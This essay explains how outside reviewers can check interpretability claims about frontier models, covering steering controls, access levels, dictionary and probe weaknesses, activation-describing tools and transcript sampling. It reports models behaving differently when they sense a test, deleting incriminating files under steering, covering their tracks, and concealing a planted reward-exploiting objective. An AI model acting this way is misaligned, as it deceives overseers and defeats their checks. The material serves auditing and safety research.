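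As a control, the researchers steered the model along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of testing less than the chosen features did, and it produced no misbehaviour. If each control ran on all 100 scenarios, the controls produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, compared with 8 or 9 in 100 for the worst of 14 directions. That gap is far too large to be chance, even allowing for the selection of the worst direction. This is good evidence that strong steering does not by itself make this model misbehave.

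The evidence about what the pushes did is weaker. The researchers gave the dictionary features a common strength but did not equalise the four sentence-pair directions, so the controls match only the ten dictionary features among the 14 directions. They chose the strengths by trial and error, looking for large effects without obvious damage. They also used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts, but a coherent transcript can still come from a model that is reasoning less well than usual.

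In one published example of why this matters, the model plays an assistant whose company has been sharing trade techniques with students, and it gets a chance to delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. Normally it refuses without mentioning a test. When researchers suppress the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it does its routine tasks and then deletes the files, with no visible reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the suppression may have put the model into a mode where it takes every natural action available, or may have degraded its reasoning. The second possibility is the critics' objection in the invented dispute. Aranguri and Bloom's later criticism concerned a similar direction.

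The result also depended on the scenarios and the checkpoint. Suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. The earlier checkpoint was much more sensitive, and in some conditions misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. A reviewer who received that checkpoint by mistake would report a far larger effect than the company published for the final model.

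Anthropic also tried an analysis that requires only recorded activations. It ran the earlier checkpoint ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and checked whether the strength of the four features predicted which runs went wrong. Among runs where the model did not mention testing, the features predicted this only slightly better than chance. An outsider with only the recordings would have found a weak correlation and could not have determined its cause.

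Even well-matched random controls show only what an unrelated push does, not the effect of a push that partly overlaps with test awareness, such as one for formal warnings. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly all close to perpendicular to the direction under test. For two random directions, the typical cosine (a measure of overlap, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular) is one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In the example model that is 1/128, or about 0.008. The reviewer should therefore include some controls that partly overlap with test awareness, and some built by the developer's own method from irrelevant material, like the sentences about trains that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview.

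The number of controls matters too. If the disputed feature were no different from ten controls, it would still have the largest effect of the eleven about one time in eleven. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 controls, and the reviewer can add the other nine only if access lasts beyond the first batch.

### The case for letting outsiders in

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, every publicly known voluntary outside audit of the leading models had been black-box. They argued that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers rely on guesses and can miss a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's own explanations are not much help, because they often don't match what drove its answer.

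They also argued that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is flattery, in which a model adjusts its answers to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of sample conversations. The reasoning is sound, but this condition will seldom be met. When a user writes "I'm a conservative", a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode that fact, whether or not the model then flatters the user. A classifier that fails to find it may just be a poor classifier.

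This argument concerns auditors searching a model for unknown problems, which is at least possible from the outside. A reviewer doesn't need most of it, because the developer of the example model has already made a claim about a feature, and nobody can test that claim without some access to the feature.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) is closer to the reviewer's situation. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deception, published the piece in May with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. The piece argues that a model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently afterwards, and that reading the model's written reasoning catches this only when the model writes it down.

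Apollo Research also describes an experiment with OpenAI that needed no access to activations. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about possibly being in a test raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is a causal test, and it avoids much of the worry about damage because the model still reads ordinary text. However, it covers only the test awareness that appears in a model's written reasoning. It might have worked well on Sonnet 4.5, whose reasoning mentioned testing most of the time, but it would miss most of the test awareness in Mythos Preview, which was unspoken.

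Outside reviewers may not get even a model's written reasoning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had the full reasoning of the three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, but not that of GPT-5.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have activations, fine-tuning, raw reasoning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its own model to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. It also proposes a general parity rule, under which outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else works as well. Apollo would be among the firms to benefit, but the rule is a good one for disputed findings. It would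 let a reviewer steer the model when the developer had done so to get its result, but would not entitle the reviewer to fine-tuning when the developer had only read a probe.

### Three proposed access levels

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to standardize such demands into three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to work. They connect these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves open what that means.

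Access Level 1 is black-box and gives evaluators at least 20 working days with several checkpoints, raw reasoning and versions without safety training. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, control over token sampling, output token probabilities and the responses of the model's safety filters. Access Level 3 also lets evaluators view and change activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tune the model towards a goal of their choosing. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly feasible for frontier companies today. They describe Level 3 as more experimental and suited, for example, to evaluations that a release decision depends on.

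The gap between Levels 2 and 3 is awkward for a reviewer of interpretability findings. Charnock and colleagues' general classification lists viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box. Level 2 is meant to be the grey-box level, but its list of model access omits activations. A reviewer with everything on that list could retrain the model but still not read a single feature. Casper and colleagues divide access differently, and their table of techniques puts both fine-tuning and interpretability beyond grey-box access.

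The agreement should therefore list the permitted operations instead of relying on labels such as "white-box" or "grey-box". In the example, it might let the reviewer read activations at the dictionary's layer for any text, add any direction at that layer at any strength up to an agreed limit, and generate as many runs as the statistics require. The reviewer also needs access to the exact checkpoint. None of this requires fine-tuning or a copy of the weights, so a developer worried about weight theft can agree to all of it.

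In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Demands for access have since grown. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for access equivalent to an employee's, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with Charnock as first author, recommended that companies start hosting such assessments immediately. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

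### Whether more access is always better

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each extra level of access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to perform audit tasks and varied each network's access to the model, number of examples and size. One task was to detect lies told by four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights.

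The lies came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The detector first received only the question and the reply. It then also received a summary of the reply's token probabilities, and after that the activations of one layer at a time, starting 97% of the way through the model and moving toward earlier layers.

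Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Small samples make the measure noisy. With 6 forbidden actions in 200 runs, as in the example model's recordings, a feature that predicted nothing would score between about 0.26 and 0.74 in 19 cases out of 20.

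Giving the detector access to the layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. More transcripts did not fully make up for missing internals. The detector scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. With all 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

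The results behind these averages vary widely between models. From the text alone, the detector reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where extra transcripts could replace them. A rule about access based on one model could easily be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power are partly interchangeable, which gives auditors and companies room to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues had earlier taken nearly the opposite view, that one kind of access does not seem to replace another. For lie detection, the answer seems to fall between these views and to vary by model. A developer might still cite Goyal and colleagues' results and offer a reviewer thousands of extra transcripts, or access to only the last layer, instead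 of what the reviewer requested.

That offer would suit someone building a lie detector from scratch, who can use any signal that works, but a reviewer repeating a specified analysis needs the same signal the analysis used. The dictionaries for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview each take activations from a much lower layer, so activations from 97% of the way up won't work with either. Transcripts don't contain feature strengths, however many the reviewer gets. The study does support the developer's point that a reviewer can do a lot with a single layer, provided it is the layer the analysis uses.

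The small gains from deeper layers may understate how useful those layers are on their own. The study scored each layer only on what it added to the layers already included, so a middle layer might have done very well alone and still have added almost nothing as the fifth layer. The detectors also only read activations, so the study doesn't show how much a reviewer gains from being able to steer the model.

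Goyal and colleagues also tested, in simulation, whether a reviewer could detect a developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. A detector that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction never did better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the last layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first layer raised it by another 0.05. The models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the figures will not carry over to a frontier model. Deeper access would probably still help, because faking several layers that fit together is harder than faking one answer.

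The most useful warning for a reviewer is that the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the layers and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when the lie was a model choosing a different answer because the question had a harmful purpose. More training data usually made the transfer slightly worse, and more layers also made it worse for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

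A reviewer who tries the developer's probe on new scenarios may see a similar drop. That would show that the probe is narrow, which matters if the company uses it to monitor the model, but the original finding could still be true of the scenarios the developer reported. The written claim for the example model specifies the checkpoint, layer and strength. It should also specify which kinds of scenario it covers, because otherwise the two sides will argue about whether a failure on a new kind counts.

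## The original dictionaries, probes and analysis code

The "this is a test" feature belongs to the dictionary, which the developer trained after the example model and saved in a separate file. Even a reviewer with every kind of access to the model would not find the feature in its weights. A probe is also a separate file. Without these files, the reviewer can only train replacements, and a replacement dictionary may well lack the disputed feature even if the developer's finding is correct.

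### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because features come in no particular order, the researchers used a matching algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with a single feature in the other and maximizes the pairs' average similarity.

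Every feature has encoder weights *w*, which read the feature from the activations, and decoder weights *d*, the direction researchers steer with. Paulo and Belrose called a feature shared if both sets of weights matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this standard. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% did.

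Training more dictionaries helps little. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. If the developer's feature were typical, a reviewer who trained eight new dictionaries would still have about a one-in-three chance of not finding it. Some of the unmatched features also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly well where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words.

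So a feature's absence from a new dictionary does not refute the original finding. How strongly it counts as evidence against the finding depends on the dictionary's design. An older design, which sets negative strengths to zero, gave more stable features than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features per token. Earlier studies of the older design on GPT-2 found that dictionaries shared more than 90% of their features, but those dictionaries were smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger ones share a smaller proportion. Templeton and colleagues used the older design at a very large size, so it is hard to tell from these results how stable a frontier developer's features would be.

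A reviewer who trains on less data will find even fewer matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On one Gemma model, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so a reviewer might stop once the reconstruction looked good, and would then recover almost none of the developer's features.

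Ghosh and colleagues also describe later work by Gerasimov and others that makes the instability look less serious. Features that change from one training run to the next contribute little to reconstruction, and they cluster in regions of activation space that recur across runs. Two dictionaries may therefore divide the same region differently. The reviewer can check this by testing whether a few new features add up to the original direction, which requires the developer's decoder weights.

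### What the developer should hand over

Google DeepMind's release of more than 400 dictionaries for its open Gemma 2 models is a useful precedent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) documents most of the details an outsider needs to run them. The developer of the example model should provide at least the following.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights and offsets | The reviewer cannot read the feature |
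| Decoder weights | The reviewer cannot suppress the feature or build matched controls |
| Exact layer, and position within the layer | The dictionary returns plausible strengths for the wrong numbers |
| Scaling constants | Features appear active when they are not, or the reverse |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Strengths attach to the wrong words |
| The checkpoint used to train the tool | A mismatch between tool and model looks like a failed finding |
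| Activation threshold | The number of "active" transcripts changes |
| Steering strength, and the tokens it applies to | The effect disappears, or the model breaks down |
| Source of each label: passages, prompts and scores | The reviewer cannot tell a tested label from a guess |
| Labelled examples used to train a probe | Misleading cues in the examples stay hidden |
| Code, software settings and random seeds | Nobody can trace the cause of a mismatch |
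| Other features and probes tried and dropped | A lucky result looks like a planned one |

Even the items that sound trivial matter, because a label such as "layer 20" is ambiguous. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 20 is the twenty-first, and they trained dictionaries at three different points within a layer.

Scaling constants cause worse trouble. Researchers usually multiply activations by a fixed number before training a dictionary, and they follow different conventions. Templeton and colleagues made the average squared length of the activations equal to the number of entries, while Lieberum and colleagues made it equal to 1. On the example model, whose activations have 16,384 entries, the first convention gives activations 128 times as long as the second. Suppose a feature's correct reading is

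$$w \cdot h + b = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$$

so that it is barely active. If the reviewer feeds in activations 128 times too long, the first term becomes 64 and the reading becomes 63.6. A faint trace of "this is a test" now looks overwhelming. Lieberum and colleagues prevented this by building the constant into the weights before releasing them, and any developer could do the same.

A lab may be reluctant to share its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a simplified one in their publication for safety and competitive reasons, so a reviewer can't rely on the published excerpts to show exactly where a feature was active. The prompt template matters because it adds text that users never see. Llama's template, for instance, inserts a date before the instructions, which shifts every later token. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries without the tokens that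 mark the beginning and end of a text, so feature strengths at those tokens mean little.

The checkpoint needs an exact name because a single report can cover several, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview card does.

For a probe, the labelled examples matter as much as the weights. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on cases that separate truth from some other property. In one test, the user asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The true answer comes in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so a probe that has actually learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. In several of the original training sets, the instructions given to the model were enough to predict whether an example was honest.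 A reviewer could spot that within minutes of opening the data, but would struggle to infer it from the probe's weights.

Developers will probably find the last row of the table the most awkward. In the example, if suppression had no effect, a rise as large as the one from 6 to 18 would occur by chance about once in a hundred tries. But if the developer had tried 50 features and reported the best, the chance of at least one such rise would be nearly 40%, assuming the tries were independent. The reviewer therefore needs the list of everything the developer tried, including features it abandoned after a quick look.

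### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for 2,000 transcripts

Suppose the example model's developer also has a deception probe, with a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. The developer runs the probe on its 2,000 agent transcripts, 20 of which contain deception. At that rate, the other 1,980 produce about 20 false alarms. Even if the probe catches every real case, about half of its alarms will be false.

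Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a much-tested deception probe in 2025, trained on activations from contrasting pairs of prompts. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the original work reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The discrepancy would have been very hard to trace without the code.

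The threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate on agent transcripts, which are full of commands, file listings and error messages. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of this problem in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards: a threshold set on one collection of harmless text may not keep its false-alarm rate on real traffic. The table shows what would happen if the rate on agent text were 3%, a figure chosen for illustration.

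| Probe's performance | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every case, 1% false alarms | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Catches 73.2%, 1% false alarms | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Catches 73.2%, 3% false alarms | 15 | 59 | 20% |

A developer that counted alarms and reported deception in 74 transcripts would be overstating the true number nearly fourfold.

A high AUROC does not rule this out. *AgentDecept* (2026) had a smaller open model read transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent, and tested a probe for falsification on the smaller model's activations. The AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. At 1% it caught 18.9%, which would be about 4 of the 20 in the example.

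Those false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and the rate for a whole transcript can be much higher. If a harmless transcript has 50 turns and each has a 1% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Out of 1,980 such transcripts, nearly 800 would be falsely flagged. Turns in the same transcript aren't independent, so the real number would probably be lower, but the developer still has to say whether its 1% refers to turns or to whole transcripts, and how it combines scores from different turns.

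The reviewer can measure the false-alarm rate by running the probe on agent transcripts known to be harmless. With 1,000 transcripts and a true rate of 1%, the measurement would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

Differences in hardware settings matter much less, as long as the text stays fixed. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) varied the batch size and number format on three small open models. The probes' classifications changed in 0.076% of cases when both runs processed the same prompt, and in 12.9% when the runs had generated different text. This is another reason to replay saved transcripts before generating new ones.

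### Tools that describe activations in words

Some striking claims about Mythos Preview came from a model that describes activations in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic builds such models. A natural language autoencoder has two halves. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description a few short passages long. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

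Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training then has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many snippets of text, with instructions to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
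2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions and earns a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style, so that it doesn't drift into a private code.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

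Here *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, but nothing in the training rewards a description for being true.

The tool starts as a copy of the model's weights, so sharing it means sharing those weights. For the example model, the verbaliser would be a lightly retrained copy of all 1 trillion weights. If the tool read a layer two thirds of the way up, as Anthropic's usually do, the reconstructor would contain roughly another two thirds of a trillion. Anyone who obtained these files would probably have most of what makes the original valuable. The reviewer will therefore have to use the verbaliser on machines the developer controls, choosing the tokens and receiving the descriptions. Sharing a dictionary would not expose the model in this way. One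 with 34 million features would hold about 1.1 trillion numbers for this model, more than the model itself, but nobody could use it to generate text.

Anthropic released its training code and finished tools for open models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists four of these models: one Qwen model, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can try the open-model tools on the website Neuronpedia. The release did not include the tools for Claude, so outsiders can study the method but not the findings about Claude.

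### How well the descriptions hold up

Anthropic used these tools in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and looked for independent evidence to support their output. In one case, an early checkpoint answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong corroboration because the faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were right.

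In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. Attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how dictionary features contributed to an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the reported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone, which may be right, but the graphs don't test that conclusion.

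Unspoken test awareness can't be checked directly, so the researchers tested whether their measurement moved as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards test awareness, fell when they steered away, and tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an internal state tracking artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have moved the same way. They are right that these checks can't separate "this prompt looks artificial" from "I am being tested". The same objection applies to the feature in the example model.

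In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one of the released tools, using the tool's own reconstructor to score descriptions. The reconstructor scored a description of the right activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from guessing. This second test had only 35 pairs and covered only claims about the text, not about the model's intentions. Still, the result fits Anthropic's own warning about made-up details.

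Training a new verbaliser would not resolve these doubts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained 12 of them on a small Qwen model, using four recipes with three random seeds each. One test measured whether the descriptions revealed that the model represented its own output as made up. Its results varied so much between seeds that the researchers didn't use it to compare recipes. On two other tests, scores rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. A new verbaliser could therefore match the original's reconstruction score without ever producing a description that mentions a grader. The reviewer needs the original verbaliser, saved at the training step used for the finding.

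The tool also has to suit the checkpoint. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried the released tools on retrained versions of the models they were built for. With light retraining, the Qwen and Gemma tools worked about as well as before, but the Llama tool's fraction of variance explained fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the retraining. The Qwen tool was useless on a Qwen model that had been heavily retrained on code. Anthropic usually starts its tools from early post-training snapshots and reports that they seem to transfer well, but it did not study this carefully. The reviewer can measure the fraction of variance explained on the disputed checkpoint before reading any descriptions.

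The verbaliser's wording is partly random, so it will vary between runs even with the right tool and checkpoint. Reviewers therefore have to turn a claim such as "the model was thinking about a grader" into a count, which depends on further choices. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had an AI grader read the description at each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This rule, which they call arbitrary, flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both about designing evaluations. Taking more tokens would flag more transcripts even if the model stayed the same.

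The results also depend on which layer the tool is built on. In a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grader, a tool built on a layer just below the model's midpoint produced descriptions of those flaws as a known phenomenon. A tool built two thirds of the way up did not, though its output included some of the specific habits involved.

A reviewer could easily fail to reproduce one of the paper's experiments for reasons unrelated to whether the finding is correct. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered in a random direction. But they warn that the original behaviour depends on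 small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and "appears non-replicable on the public API". Without those settings, a reviewer who had the tool would probably get an odd number and have no unusual behaviour to explain.

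## Prompts, transcripts and training records

With the original dictionary and the right checkpoint, the reviewer can measure the "this is a test" feature on any text. To repeat the finding, the reviewer also needs the text the developer used. Answering most of the other questions in the dispute requires data that the developer never published. The table lists what to request, starting with what the reviewer needs most.

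| Data | What fails without it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact inputs | The re-run | The 200 scenarios, with hidden instructions, tool definitions and tool outputs |
| Comparison inputs | A new test of the label | Ordinary agent work, where the feature should stay silent |
| A probe's labelled examples | A re-fit of the probe | The honest and deceptive replies behind the deception probe |
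| The full pool | A new test of how common the pattern is | All 2,000 agent transcripts, including the dull ones |
| The dictionary's corpus | A re-fit of the dictionary | The text whose activations the developer trained it on |
| Records of the model's training | A new test of where the behaviour came from | Whether training included similar scenarios |

A reviewer needs the complete inputs, including any hidden instructions. In the experiment where a rigged tool returned 492, hidden instructions told the model that users could not see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not publish the wording, and an outsider who tried the same sum without it would be running a different experiment.

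A reviewer also needs to know which tools the model had. In one training episode from Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. A reviewer who didn't know about the bug might think the model was defying a deliberate restriction.

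Comparison inputs show whether an active feature means anything. For the same card, Anthropic compared the steps just before a destructive action with the steps before the model stopped to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. Patterns for positive emotions were stronger before the destructive actions. Without the second set of steps, nobody could rule out that these patterns are always that strong.

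The most useful comparisons are those most likely to produce false positives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with coding sessions, ordinary chats, and real chats that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks. If a feature meant to detect tests doesn't activate on recipe requests but does on a real user's threats, it may be detecting threats.

### Forty transcripts out of how many

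Suppose the developer publishes 40 transcripts in which the feature is active just as the model declines to break a rule. If they came from a pool of 2,000 transcripts, the pattern occurs in at least one in 50. If the developer searched 2 million, it may occur in only one in 50,000. A coincidence that rare would appear on average 40 times in 2 million transcripts, but only 0.04 times in 2,000. The 40 examples could therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on how many transcripts the developer searched.

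*Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, describes a pipeline that sampled post-training transcripts, flagged those with feature activations at the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This is a sensible way for developers to search a large pool for problems, but a cut-off that selects the top 1% of transcripts will flag 20 out of 2,000 and 20,000 out of 2 million, even if the model never misbehaves.

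According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so it must have covered more than a million transcripts. A couple of cases are enough to show that an early version could cover its tracks, but not that the "strategic manipulation" feature indicates concealment. If that feature were active in 40 cover-ups and 20,000 harmless transcripts, only about one in 500 of the transcripts where it was active would contain a cover-up.

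### Drawing a random sample

To measure how common a pattern is, the reviewer needs transcripts that the developer did not choose. The developer first lists every transcript in the pool and sends the reviewer a hash of the list, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the list later. The reviewer then picks a random seed and uses it to draw, say, 300 entries. The developer has to produce those 300 without substitutions, and the reviewer reports any that are missing. The reviewer should also compare the length of the list with the developer's usage logs, since a random sample from an incomplete list is still biased.

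If 2% of the pool shows the pattern, a sample of 300 will contain about six cases, and the chance of finding none is 0.2%. If the rate is one in 50,000, the sample will almost certainly contain none, and the reviewer would need about 150,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. When the pattern is that rare, it makes sense to sample the flagged transcripts separately from the rest. Even then, finding nothing in 300 unflagged transcripts shows only that the rate among them is probably below 1%, which in a pool of 2 million could still leave nearly 20,000 missed cases.

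An AI grader can read far more than a person can, but someone needs to check its grades. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 of the verbaliser's descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time.

The parties also have to agree on whether a "case" is a transcript or a single turn. Counting turns instead of transcripts would have made Anthropic's 29% figure for unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview far lower.

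### Writing tests the developer has not seen

Published tests are a poor source of new inputs because developers can train on them and models may recognise them. On some well-known benchmarks, the verbaliser's output for Claude Opus 4.6 included the benchmark's name. The reviewer should write new inputs after the developer has fixed the checkpoint, the dictionary and the feature. Running these inputs sends them through the developer's servers, and they cannot be assumed unseen after that, so the reviewer should run the decisive test before any casual trials with the same material.

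For the example, the reviewer could write two versions of each scenario with the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with existing tests. They had Claude turn a chemistry exam question with four lettered answers into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. They kept the hidden instructions fixed and spot-checked that the task hadn't changed.

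Agent scenarios are harder to fake because they need believable files, logs and tool outputs. Work from March 2026, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, measures how easily audit transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and what changes when the auditor gets real deployment resources. A reviewer should ask for such resources too, since an obviously fake file system may activate the feature just because it looks fake.

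### Searching for a planted objective

Training records come last in the table because the disputed claim can be tested without them. They matter more for explaining why a model behaves as it does. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 auditing game in which four teams tried to identify an objective that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had hidden in a model.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which automatically score replies during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

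*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team was limited to the API, and the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

Later versions of the game use AI agents, which can play it many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be somewhat inflated.

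The dictionary's training corpus also mattered. Agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose corpus lacked the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a dictionary may work partly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. Their own dictionary, trained on generic text, had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias. A reviewer who re-fits a dictionary on a substitute corpus could therefore lose the disputed feature.

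Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also varied how much training data the agents could search. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause without any training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the model, so using it requires much deeper access to the model in place of access to the data. The researchers had revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

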